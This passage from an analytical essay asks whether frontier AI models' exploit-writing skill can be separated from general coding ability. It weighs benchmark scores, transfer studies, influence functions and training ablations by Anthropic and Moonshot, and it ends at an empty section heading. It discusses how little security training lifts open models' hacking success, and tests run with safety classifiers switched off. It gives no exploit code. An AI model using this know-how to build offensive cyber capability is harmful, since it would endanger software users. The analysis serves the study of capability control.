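Four models are far too few for a serious fit, but they show that GLM-5.2's residual depends on which test is used to measure general ability. If the measure is science questions, GLM-5.2 is as capable as Opus 4.8 and has much less attack skill, which would make it a promising counterexample to the claim. If the measure is PortBench, it is simply a weaker model. The science test barely separates the four models because they all score above 90%. PortBench separates them well, but it is a programming test, so its scores don't show whether GLM-5.2 is weaker in general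 or only at programming.

GPT-5.5 nearly tied with Mythos Preview on PortBench but scored 16.5 points lower on ExploitBench. Two models can therefore be about equally good at a demanding programming task and differ considerably at writing exploits. They don't differ that much on every attack task, though. On CAISI's capture-the-flag test, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%, a difference small enough to be chance.

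Software around the model can also change its residual. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built a full pipeline around a very small model, and the pipeline found all nine flaws they had planted in a program. Without their handcrafted components, the same model found none that they could confirm by crashing the program. If a regression mixes models tested with different tools, its residuals may reflect differences between the tools rather than the models.

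### Kimi K3 and the missing exploits

Kimi K3 appears to be a generally capable model that lacks the attack skill. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, it scored 57 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which combines nine general evaluations, against 60 for Claude Fable 5, 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 for GLM-5.2. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it did not reach the last step of ExploitBench, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws, while the most cyber-capable models did so on an average of 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the overall scores as 32.2% for Kimi K3, 76.2% for the leading US models and 24.4% for GLM-5.2.

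Kimi K3 trails the US leaders on ExploitBench by more than the small gap in general ability would suggest. It scored six points higher than GLM-5.2 on the general index and about eight points higher on ExploitBench. At that rate, another three points on the general index would bring its ExploitBench score to about 36%, less than half of what the US leaders achieved. The gap was smaller in the simulated corporate network, where Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leaders and 11 for GLM-5.2.

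Part of the gap arises because the two institutes compared Kimi K3 with the US models that have the strongest cyber skills. The gap would look large even if Kimi K3's cyber skills were typical for its general ability. GPT-5.5, which scored 40.7% in CAISI's earlier test, would have been a much closer match, though scores from separate rounds of testing are only roughly comparable. The institutes also ran only a limited set of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they estimated its overall cyber capability from ExploitBench alone.

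The Decoder suggests that distillation, training one model on another's answers, may explain the rest. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced attack requests, so answers copied from Fable would contain plenty of general programming but few exploits. If this happened, it would count against the inseparability claim, because Moonshot would have accidentally filtered out attack material while keeping most of the general ability. But neither institute tested the idea, and the training data are not public.

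The pattern is also older than the alleged copying. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, months before Fable 5 came out. The model scored 93.1% on a set of competition mathematics problems, slightly above GPT-5, but only 40.0% on the hacking test Cybench, where GPT-5 scored 73.5%. It was also behind on software engineering, but by less. NIST had earlier found that models from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, trailed most on software engineering and cyber tasks. Copying from Fable may have added to the gap, but it can't fully explain it.

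Kimi K3's general scores may overstate its ability. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to well-known benchmarks. That would place a model too far to the right on the plot and make its attack score look unusually low. GLM-5.2 shows how much this can matter: it looks level with Opus 4.8 on public science questions but falls 19 points behind on a private programming test.

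Alternatively, Kimi K3 may have the knowledge but struggle to apply it in long tasks. The security company Irregular ran its own copy of the model and found it strong on short, well-defined attacks, including browser exploitation. Kimi K3 was also the first open-weight model in Irregular's tests to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, its suite of long cyber tasks. Irregular attributes the remaining gap more to difficulty keeping a long operation coherent and recovering from setbacks than to a lack of basic security knowledge. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* raises the same possibility for other open models that stall partway through a simulated network. This weakness would also affect ordinary long projects, so it would count as a lack of general ability that short tests had missed.

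In general, Chinese open-weight models do not seem to have less attack skill than their overall ability predicts. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and similar in cyber capability to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. By that measure, GLM-5.2 was slightly less behind in attack skill than in overall capability.

I'd treat Kimi K3 as a possible counterexample and no more.

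The model's score on a private test of long programming tasks, such as PortBench, would be more informative than another public benchmark score. If it matched the leading US models on that test but still could not finish an exploit, general weakness would no longer explain why it trails them at exploits.

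## Does training on ordinary tasks produce the attack skill?

Comparing finished models can't show whether exploit-writing comes along with coding ability or whether developers simply train both. An experiment can, if it changes what a model trains on and holds everything else fixed. In a transfer study, researchers make several copies of one model, train each copy on a different family of tasks, and test every copy on all the families. They record the results in a matrix of gains:

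Tᵢⱼ = sᵢ(j) − s₀(j)

Here s₀(j) is the original model's score on family j, and sᵢ(j) is the score of the copy trained on family i. Take these invented figures, in percentage points:

| Trained on | Coding tests | Exploit tests | Science tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding | +20 | +12 | +3 |
| Exploit-writing | +6 | +30 | 0 |
| Both | +21 | +34 | +3 |

Training on ordinary coding raises the exploit score by 12 points, 40% of the gain from training directly on attack tasks, so this model picks up part of the attack skill without being trained on it. The inseparability claim would still be largely false, because the copy trained on coding alone scores 22 points lower on exploits than the copy trained on both coding and attack tasks, but only one point lower on coding. If coding alone had added 30 exploit points, leaving out the attack tasks would have made little difference to the exploit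 score, and the developer's claim would have some support.

In this table, training on exploit-writing raises coding scores by six points, which suggests what a developer might lose by skipping attack training. But the bottom row shows that ordinary coding tasks already supply nearly all of that gain.

If coding practice made a model much better at writing exploits, the practice might have taught it that skill, or it might have helped the model use what it read about exploits during pretraining. To tell these apart, researchers would have to repeat the study with a starting model that had never read about exploits.

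### Transfer between ordinary subjects

How much training on one skill improves others depends heavily on the training method. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of the open-weight model Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning, imitating a larger model's worked solutions. Another learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. The average mathematics score rose from 27.7% to 49.8% with supervised fine-tuning and to 53.8% with reinforcement learning. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the score rose from 29.7% to 40.6% with reinforcement learning but fell to 21.9% with supervised fine-tuning.

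Reinforcement learning in one subject can add 11 points to a model's score in another that the training did not include. That makes Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview plausible in principle, though programming is much more familiar to a language model than exploit-writing.

Huan and colleagues also summarise transfer in a single number, the transferability index. It divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics:

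TI = 100 × ΔR(other) / ΔR(mathematics)

The index can mislead badly. A third copy, trained to imitate solutions written without extended reasoning, scored +741.5 for transfer to other reasoning tasks, although it got worse on two of the four tests. Its score on a planning test had risen from 10.7% to 69.3%, and this large relative gain outweighed the other results. Attack scores often start near zero, so the index would exaggerate transfer there too, and gains in percentage points are a safer measure.

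Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, tested how training in each of six domains affected performance in all six. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of Qwen2.5, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on 3,000 examples from a single domain. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved readily after training in other domains. Performance on logic puzzles, questions about tables and "simulation" tasks, in which a model works out what a program does without running it, improved meaningfully only after training in the same domain. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining covers mathematics, code and science so thoroughly that training in other domains is enough to bring out the ability.

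The simulation result is the most relevant to exploits, because predicting a program's behaviour seems closely related to programming, but training on code did little to improve it. Gains also shrank as tasks got harder. Training on other domains raised scores on easy programming tests, but it raised LiveCodeBench scores much less and scores on the hardest tasks in the study hardly at all. Exploit-writing is hard and much rarer in pretraining data than ordinary code, so both patterns suggest that it would need its own training. But these models were small, and a stronger model may transfer more.

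Even one cell of the matrix can change with the choice of training problems within a subject. When Cheng and colleagues trained the smaller model on a broad range of mathematics problems, it scored 82.3% on the programming test HumanEval. When they kept mainly the harder problems, it scored 73.1%.

### From ordinary coding to hacking

Training on long tasks seems to improve performance on other long tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), a single pass of reinforcement learning over 1,700 coding tasks improved a model on all six outside benchmarks, including one whose tasks last several hours, longer than any in the training set. The same group had earlier trained a model on office work that included no software engineering, and its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of changes to real software, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. These results fit Anthropic's view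 that gains in autonomy carry over to tasks a model wasn't trained on.

Gains in coding can be uneven. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *One to More, More to One*, divided 618 software tasks into three groups, one of which covers services, data and security. During reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks, some groups improved while others got worse, and the losses weren't visible in the overall score. Outsiders therefore can't tell from a developer's report of better coding whether the model improved at security work, let alone at attacks.

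In the most direct test of transfer from coding to hacking, models specialised in software engineering did worse than Qwen2.5 models of the same size. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Zero*, tested two versions of SWE-agent-LM on 323 capture-the-flag challenges. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 12.7%, compared with 23.2% for Qwen2.5. The 7-billion-parameter version solved none, compared with 10.8%. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that skill at debugging and completing code does not transfer to cybersecurity.

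That conclusion is too strong. The smaller model had largely stopped following instructions, so its score of zero is weak evidence about its hacking ability. SWE-agent-LM also learned by imitating recorded solutions, and in the mathematics experiment imitation damaged programming ability while reinforcement learning improved it. It is also unclear which model was the baseline. *Cyber-Zero* labels it Qwen2.5-Instruct, but the team's next paper gives identical scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, the model from which SWE-agent-LM was made. When Zhuo and colleagues gave both 32-billion-parameter models the same security training, the software specialist reached 26.3% and the ordinary model 27.9%, so the specialist quickly recovered most of whatever skill it had lost.

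A better test would train a model on ordinary coding by reinforcement learning and then measure how well it writes exploits. Outsiders can now attempt something close to this. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi announced the release of a 9-billion-parameter model, training tasks from several domains and the software for reinforcement learning. It reports that such training improved the small model across diverse tasks. Anyone with enough computing power could train one copy on ordinary coding and another on security tasks, then test each copy on the skill it wasn't trained on. A model of that size may be too weak to show what happens in the largest models, but the experiment would measure how much skill transfers between the two kinds of task under reinforcement learning.

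### What security training adds

Training on hacking exercises quickly improves a model's hacking. For *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo and colleagues collected public write-ups of hacking competitions and had one language model play the contestant while another imitated the computer. They trained Qwen3-32B on 9,464 of these practice sessions, and its success rate rose from 22.0% to 33.4%. For *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used real, running challenges instead, and training on only 486 successful sessions brought the same model to 31.9%.

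So few examples could hardly have taught the model to hack from scratch. It probably knew most of what it needed from pretraining and learned from the sessions how to apply that knowledge over many steps. If so, leaving attack tasks out of post-training offers little protection when the weights are open, because others can train the model on them with just as few examples.

Neither paper's main results include a test of general ability, so they don't show whether attack training helps or harms other work. The nearest evidence comes from repair training in *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which turned public reports of software flaws into more than 1,000 repair tasks and trained Qwen3-32B on another model's solutions. Qwen3-32B's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of general command-line work, rose from 12.5% to 31.3%. But the repair tasks copy Terminal-Bench's format, so some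 of the gain may come from familiarity with that format.

*CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) planted flaws in real C and C++ programs and trained models on successful work with them. Repair scores rose in all six set-ups, by 3.3 to 14.7 points. The models also improved at repairs in Python, JavaScript and Go, although the largest model gained at most 2.6 points in those languages under the stricter scoring.

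These results give a developer good reasons to train a model on security but no reason to train it on exploits, because the benefits came from repair. To show that leaving out exploit-writing makes a model worse at ordinary work, a developer would need to compare a model trained on repair with one trained on both repair and exploits, and find that the second does better at that work.

### Specialised models

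Specialised models can be much better at attacks than general models of similar overall ability. *CyberFactory* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAegis, a version of the open-weight model Qwen 3.5 trained to reproduce flaws, repair them and answer security questions. With an hour per task on CyberGym, OpenAegis reproduced 58.1% of the flaws, compared with 29.6% for the original Qwen 3.5. Two larger general models, Kimi K2.7 and GLM-5.2, reproduced 51.7% and 43.3%.

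OpenAegis is a large specialised model, with 397 billion parameters. The same pattern appears at a smaller scale in *Cyber-Zero*, where an 8-billion-parameter model with security training solved 23.2% of the challenges, slightly more than a model four times its size that had no such training.

A specialised model with high attack skill provides only one half of a double dissociation, and that half does not refute the inseparability claim. The original Qwen 3.5 is more informative. If it matches OpenAegis on general tasks, then the additional 28.5 points of attack skill contributed nothing to general ability, and a developer could have done without them. Yang and colleagues' main comparison covers only CyberGym, so someone still has to run the general tests. CyberGym also measures whether a model can trigger a flaw, which falls far short of turning it into a working exploit.

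OpenAegis and the *Cyber-Zero* models aren't narrow either, since they all began as general models that could already read code and use a computer. Their success shows that broad pretraining plus a little practice produces attack skill, but not whether a model could have that skill without the broad pretraining.

### Was Mythos Preview trained to attack?

Four days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Beren Millidge, a researcher who trains language models, proposed a different explanation. In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), he argued that most of the jump in skill came from reinforcement learning aimed directly at cyberattacks. He called the post "highly speculative" and wrote that he had no inside information.

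Millidge argues that hacking suits this kind of training unusually well, because there is plenty of software to practise on and a program can check whether an attack worked, which is far easier than devising one. Anthropic already had simulated targets from its safety tests, which it could have turned into training tasks. He also cites Mythos Preview's scores, which improved enormously on cyber tasks, substantially on software engineering and less on most other things. In his experience, larger pretraining runs bring broad, modest gains, and a spike in one skill usually means that someone trained for it.

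On the day of the announcement, Carlini and colleagues stated where the skill came from, writing that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model for it. But Millidge wrote that, as far as he could tell, Anthropic had never explicitly stated the skill's origin. The two accounts conflict unless "explicitly" allows for security exercises among the ordinary coding tasks.

The uneven scores are weaker evidence of special training than they look. Small changes in reliability compound over the many steps of an exploit, so a moderate general gain can produce a spike on the longest tasks without any special training. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 nearly tie on PortBench but are far apart on ExploitBench. This fits Millidge's account somewhat better, because the spike in exploits comes without a matching lead in demanding programming.

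He also predicted that existing open models could reach a similar level within about a year if someone built the right training tasks. OpenAegis is a step in that direction. But even if the prediction comes true, it will show only that targeted training can produce the skill. Anthropic's model could still have acquired it another way.

The versions of Mythos Preview that Anthropic saved during training would be much better evidence. If Millidge is right, the exploit score should have jumped once Anthropic added attack tasks to the training, with no comparable jump in coding. If Anthropic is right, the two scores should have climbed together, and scores on other long, difficult tasks that nobody trained for should show similar jumps. A list of the reinforcement-learning tasks would settle the factual dispute more directly. Later models are also relevant, since Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro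 both gained attack skill without attack training.

The dispute matters for separability because a developer can leave out training that it chose to add. If Millidge is right, Anthropic could have built most of Mythos Preview's general ability without most of its attack skill. But even he thinks the model needed strong coding skills before it could succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to work, so on his account some attack skill would probably remain.

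### Tracing the skill to its training data

Data attribution approaches the same question from a finished model. It estimates how much each training example contributed to something the model does. The ideal measure of a set of examples Z is the change in a score s when the developer retrains without them:

influence(Z) = s(D) − s(D without Z)

where D is all the training data. Nobody can retrain a large model for every example, so researchers use an approximation called an influence function. For a single example z among n, it is

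influence(z) ≈ −(1/n) ∇s(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The last term gives the direction in which training on the example moved the model's weights, θ, to reduce its error L. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error, accounts for how strongly the rest of the data limited that movement. The first gradient, ∇s, measures how much moving the weights in that direction changes the score. The score has to vary smoothly with the weights, so researchers would use the probability that the model assigns to a particular successful exploit instead of a count of successes.

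If the training examples that most influenced Mythos Preview's exploits were published exploits and attack exercises, Anthropic would know what to leave out next time. If they were ordinary code and debugging sessions, Anthropic's account would look much stronger.

However, attribution can badly understate the influence of one source when another teaches the same thing. Suppose a model could learn a technique equally well from exploit write-ups or from a textbook on computer memory, and its training data include both. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so each has an influence of zero, even though removing both would eliminate the skill. The formula is also most reliable for small changes to the data, and removing an entire category of text is a large change. Reinforcement learning makes attribution harder still because the model generates its own attempts during training, so removing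 one task changes all the attempts that follow.

Attribution requires the model's weights and training data, so outsiders can't apply it to a closed model without the developer's help. An auditor with that access could use attribution to choose which data to test, but would still need the developer to retrain the model without those data. To test attack tasks used in post-training, the developer would repeat the reinforcement learning without them, starting from a saved version of the model. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on this stage for its trillion-parameter MiMo-V2.6-Pro. A larger developer's run may cost far more, but the developer wouldn't have to repeat pretraining.

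## What happened when developers left attack training out?

The most direct test of an inseparability claim is to repeat part of a model's training without the attack material. In 2026, two developers did something close to this with commercial models. Anthropic avoided cybersecurity tasks when it trained two of its Claude Opus models. Moonshot AI removed security data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro and compared the result with a version that had kept the data. Outsiders can treat these releases as training ablations, which leave out one part of the training to see what depended on it. Neither company was running a controlled experiment, and some measurements are missing, but the models are far more capable than most of those in the academic transfer studies.

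### Three Claude Opus models

In April 2026, the month it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had tried to "differentially reduce" the cyber skills of Claude Opus 4.7 during training, meaning to lower them more than the model's other abilities. This is weak evidence either way, because the phrase describes only an aim. An outsider could tell whether Anthropic achieved it only by comparing Opus 4.7 with a version trained without this step, on both attack tasks and general tasks.

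Anthropic took a simpler course with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, published in July, says the company "intentionally avoided" training either model on cyber tasks. This is a stronger claim than the "did not deliberately train" in its system cards, which would also be true of a company that had never thought about the matter. But neither phrase rules out published exploits in the pretraining data.

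For the system card, Anthropic switched off the safeguards and compared Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, which was then its strongest model for cyber work. One of the tests, OSS-Fuzz, takes its targets from a Google project of the same name that feeds odd inputs to open-source programs to make them crash. The model gets about 830 starting points in 228 projects, with no hints about the flaws. It has to find a flaw, then gain as much control over the program as it can. A crash earns 0.2 points, and full control over what the program does next earns 1.0.

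Anthropic developed another test, Firefox 147, with Mozilla, the browser's maker. The model gets crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 found, sorted into 50 categories, and has to turn one into an exploit that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. It has five attempts per category, or 250 in all. The table's last column gives the rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 as a share of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.

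| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any finding | 38.5% | 79.4% | about 80% | about 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox 147, full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| ExploitBench, average steps reached (of 16) | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
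| CyScenarioBench, nine long operations | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

### Two readings of the same scores

The rise in exploit-writing from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 favours entanglement. Anthropic says it trained neither model on cyber tasks, yet the number of working Firefox exploits rose from 22 to 131. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 produced two full exploits and Opus 5 produced 99. Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic also says it did not deliberately train on such tasks, produced none. If Anthropic's account is right, leaving out the tasks did not keep Opus's exploit-writing at a low level for even one release.

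CAISI's small comparison offers similar, though more limited, evidence from Opus 4.8. The model's ExploitBench score was no lower than its general ability predicted, so avoiding cyber tasks in training had not visibly reduced it.

Opus 5 may still have seen some attack material in its training data. The data run to May 2026, by which time Anthropic had published detailed accounts of how Mythos Preview wrote its exploits. The data also include text generated by other models, which Anthropic does not name in the system card's description of the training. If a Mythos model wrote some of that text, Opus 5 could have learned exploit techniques without attempting a cyber task. General improvements are still a more likely explanation for most of the rise, because scores went up on every test, including the private challenges of CyScenarioBench.

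The argument for partial separability starts from how close Opus 5 is to Mythos 5 in other respects. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 beats every other model on Frontier-Bench, a test of software engineering. On CursorBench, another coding test, it scores within 0.5% of Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are also comparable at AI research tasks. On the harder version of a task that involved speeding up language-model training, Opus 5 averaged a speed-up of 14.2 times and Mythos 5 averaged 8.4 times. At writing a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, Opus 5 passed 80.9% of the complex tests and Mythos 5 passed 85.3%.

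A generally weaker model that wrote working Firefox exploits only 52% of the time would probably trail Mythos 5 on ordinary work by much more than Opus 5 does. Opus 5 therefore seems to pass the comparison with a weaker model, at least for part of the skill.

The Firefox scores also show that Opus 5 falls short at turning partial control into a complete exploit. It got at least as far as controlling one of the processor's registers, the small stores that hold the values a program is working on, in 218 attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in 225. From there, Mythos 5 completed the exploit 98% of the time, Opus 5 60% and Opus 4.8 13%. The testers give the model the crashes, so the similar partial scores don't support Anthropic's inference that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws. The evidence on finding flaws comes from OSS-Fuzz.

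A modest difference in reliability could explain the gap in completed exploits. If finishing an exploit takes ten more steps, success rates of 99.8% per step for Mythos 5 and 95% for Opus 5 would produce the gap. Such a difference should also appear in other long tasks, but the evidence is mixed. Opus 5 matches or beats Mythos 5 on several demanding coding tests, which suggests that it lacks something specific to exploits. But Anthropic judges Mythos 5 stronger at long, autonomous research in biology, so Mythos 5 may be better at the longest and hardest work of any kind, including writing exploits.

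The size of the exploit gap depends on the test, too. On OSS-Fuzz, the difference between four and 13 full exploits is proportionally large but could arise by chance about one time in twenty. The 250 Firefox attempts provide less evidence than 250 independent attempts would, because the model can choose which crash to work on and may keep returning to the same few flaws, as Mythos Preview did with two. A model that misses one easily exploited flaw could therefore fail many attempts for the same reason.

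ExploitBench suits this comparison better because it assigns the model each of 41 flaws in turn. There Opus 5 closed three quarters of the gap with Mythos 5 in full exploits and more of it in average progress. Part of the remaining gap was due to Opus 5 stopping early. When the testing software told it to keep trying, its average rose from 9.62 steps to 10.14. On ExploitGym, which also asks for exploits of known flaws, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 with a limit of two hours per task.

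Opus 5 had mixed results on network intrusion. It completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, in eight of ten attempts, which AISI considered comparable to Mythos 5. On Doing Life, a newer network with some basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one further than any previous model, but it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. It was clearly behind Mythos 5 on CyScenarioBench, where an attacker has to deal with monitoring, wrong turns and mistakes over a long operation.

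### Did Mythos 5 have the training that Opus 5 missed?

The comparison is a training ablation only if Anthropic trained Mythos 5 on cyber tasks. The description of training data in the Mythos 5 system card doesn't settle whether it did. The description doesn't mention cybersecurity, and its wording is almost the same as in the cards for Mythos Preview and Opus 5. The Opus 5 announcement uses the phrase "intentionally avoided" only for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which hints that Anthropic treated Mythos 5 differently. But that hint fits poorly with Anthropic's statement that it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to attack.

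If Mythos 5 did have such training, the missing tasks may explain much of the exploit gap, and Anthropic has a way to build a strong coding model that is noticeably worse at writing exploits. If it had none, the gap must come from some other difference between the models. One plausible difference is size, since Opus 5 costs half as much as Fable 5 and may well be smaller.

Either way, Opus 5 is a highly capable model that lacks some of the exploit skill of the most closely related model. This is evidence against a strong version of the inseparability claim, even if nobody can say which choice produced the difference. It does little to undermine the weaker claim that a very capable model will always have substantial exploit skill, because Opus 5 finished an exploit in more than half of its Firefox attempts.

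Later models have not resolved this. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests, including ExploitBench, so the gap between the two model lines has persisted. But Mythos 5.1 differs from Opus 5 in even more ways than Mythos 5 did. Claude Opus 5.5 would be more informative if Anthropic again kept cyber tasks out of its training. The case for separability would be much stronger if Opus 5.5 overtook Mythos 5 in other areas but still trailed it at writing exploits. If it matched Mythos 5 at writing exploits, the gap was only a delay.

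Scores taken with safeguards off could help determine which of these outcomes occurred. But on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the results for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 come from tests with safeguards on unless otherwise noted, so a cyber score may be low only because a classifier intervened. According to the page, each lab's CyScenarioBench score also comes from a different set of tasks, so those scores can't be used to compare Anthropic's models with OpenAI's.

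### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without security data

Moonshot came closer to a proper experiment in October 2026, when it compared two versions of the same model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as Moonshot increased post-training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the mid-training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It then removed both from the version it meant to release and kept the general coding tasks.

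Moonshot measured the effect with its own test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js. The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint. It then has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice with the usual protections switched on. The version trained on the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also reports scores on the same test of 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3 and 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash.

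These numbers allow a rough estimate of r, the share of the skill removed. The natural reference is Kimi K3, the model from which Moonshot started:

r = (90.5 − 81.0) / (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 0.17

So the removal undid about 17% of the gain over Kimi K3. Percentage points understate changes near the top of a scale, where a model has few tasks left to gain or lose. Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, correct for this:

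logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The scores become 2.25 with the security data, 1.45 without them and −0.69 for Kimi K3. By this measure, removing the data undid 0.80 of the 2.94 gain over Kimi K3, or 27%.

Allowing three attempts also makes the versions look more alike. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the chance of success on a single attempt would be about 54% with the security data, 42% without it and 13% for Kimi K3. Removing the data would then have undone 28% of the gain. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so these figures are only a guide, but they suggest that 17% is a low estimate.

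All these estimates leave most of the gain in place. If Moonshot was right that the gain came from security text and security tasks, removing them should have eliminated most of it. The filter may have missed much of the relevant material, or general coding practice may have been enough to bring out what the model already knew, so that the security tasks added little.

Moonshot AI left in place anything that Kimi K3 had learned about exploits in pretraining. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", with far more computing power spent on post-training. The blog doesn't make clear how Moonshot removed data from mid-training, which comes before post-training. Moonshot may have repeated mid-training from an earlier saved version, or it may have started from a Kimi K3 that had already seen some of the material.

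Maier goes further and concludes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose and that the skill came with broad coding data. But Moonshot found security tasks in its own reinforcement learning. Unless these were purely defensive, someone chose to train the model on something close to hacking. The comparison can show how much the security material added to the effect of the other training. To show whether coding data alone produce the skill, Moonshot would also have had to remove security text from pretraining.

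Moonshot was also not trying to eliminate the skill. Maier reports that the company wanted to avoid publishing weights that would extend the limits of cyber capability, and considered it sufficient that K3.1 Pro stayed behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, for example when they check old code that rarely gets a security review. Moonshot therefore had no reason to filter as hard as it could, so the result is weak evidence of how much a determined attempt would remove.

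### How many tasks?

The difference between 90.5% and 81.0% may not be real, because the test may have had only 21 tasks. In that case, the version with security data solved 19, the released version 17, V4.1-Flash 18 and Kimi K3 seven. A test with fewer than 200 tasks could produce these four rounded scores only if the number of tasks were a multiple of 21. Neither Maier nor Constantin gives the number of tasks, but 21 is the simplest explanation.

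If so, the measured effect of the removal is two tasks. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two proportions in small samples, gives a p-value of 0.66, meaning that if the removal had made no difference, chance would produce a gap of two or more tasks about two times in three. A rough 95% interval for the true effect runs from a reduction of about 32 percentage points to an increase of about 13.

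Fisher's test assumes that the two versions were given separate sets of tasks. They were given the same ones, so a paired test, which uses only the tasks on which the versions disagreed, is more appropriate. The strongest case for a real effect is that the released version failed two tasks that the other solved and solved none that the other failed. Even then, the p-value would be 0.5. If there were really 42 tasks and a difference of four, chance would still be a reasonable explanation.

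The number of tasks needed to detect a difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With success rates of 90.5% and 81.0%, n is about 210 tasks per version. A paired test needs fewer, perhaps as few as 80, if the filtered version almost never solves a task the other fails. With 21 tasks, Moonshot had less than a one-in-six chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

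The same 21 tasks are enough to show that K3.1 Pro is much better than Kimi K3 at this work. The released version of K3.1 Pro solved ten more of them than Kimi K3 did, a difference that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. So the evidence that most of the skill survived the removal is considerably stronger than the evidence that the removal had any effect.

Moonshot's test also seems easier than ExploitBench. Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, but when NIST and AISI gave it the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice. A score of 81% on Moonshot's tasks therefore doesn't mean that K3.1 Pro could exploit four out of five flaws in general. A harder test might separate the two versions more clearly, because neither would score near the maximum.

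### What did the removal cost?

To test an inseparability claim, we need to know how much general ability is lost when the dangerous skill is removed. Maier and Constantin report the unfiltered version's exploit score but not its general score, so this loss, c, is unknown.

Leaving out the security data probably did not seriously harm K3.1 Pro's coding. Moonshot reports that the released version scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Moonshot's own test of long coding projects, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%, up from 55.95% for Kimi K3. If the harm had been serious, Moonshot would have given up a model well ahead of the best public ones, which is possible but unlikely.

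Even if c was close to zero, the result would not refute the inseparability claim. If the claim is true, r stays small whenever c is small, and r may have been small here. But a cautious filter applied late in training would give the same result whether or not the skill is separable. To test whether it is, Moonshot would have to remove progressively more security material, starting earlier in training, and report both scores each time. If the exploit score eventually fell a long way while coding held steady, that would be evidence against the claim. If coding fell as well, that would support it.

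Moonshot could easily supply the missing general scores, since it has already trained both versions. Outsiders can run any test on the released model, whose weights have been public since November, but they cannot reconstruct the other version from it.

### The December range tests

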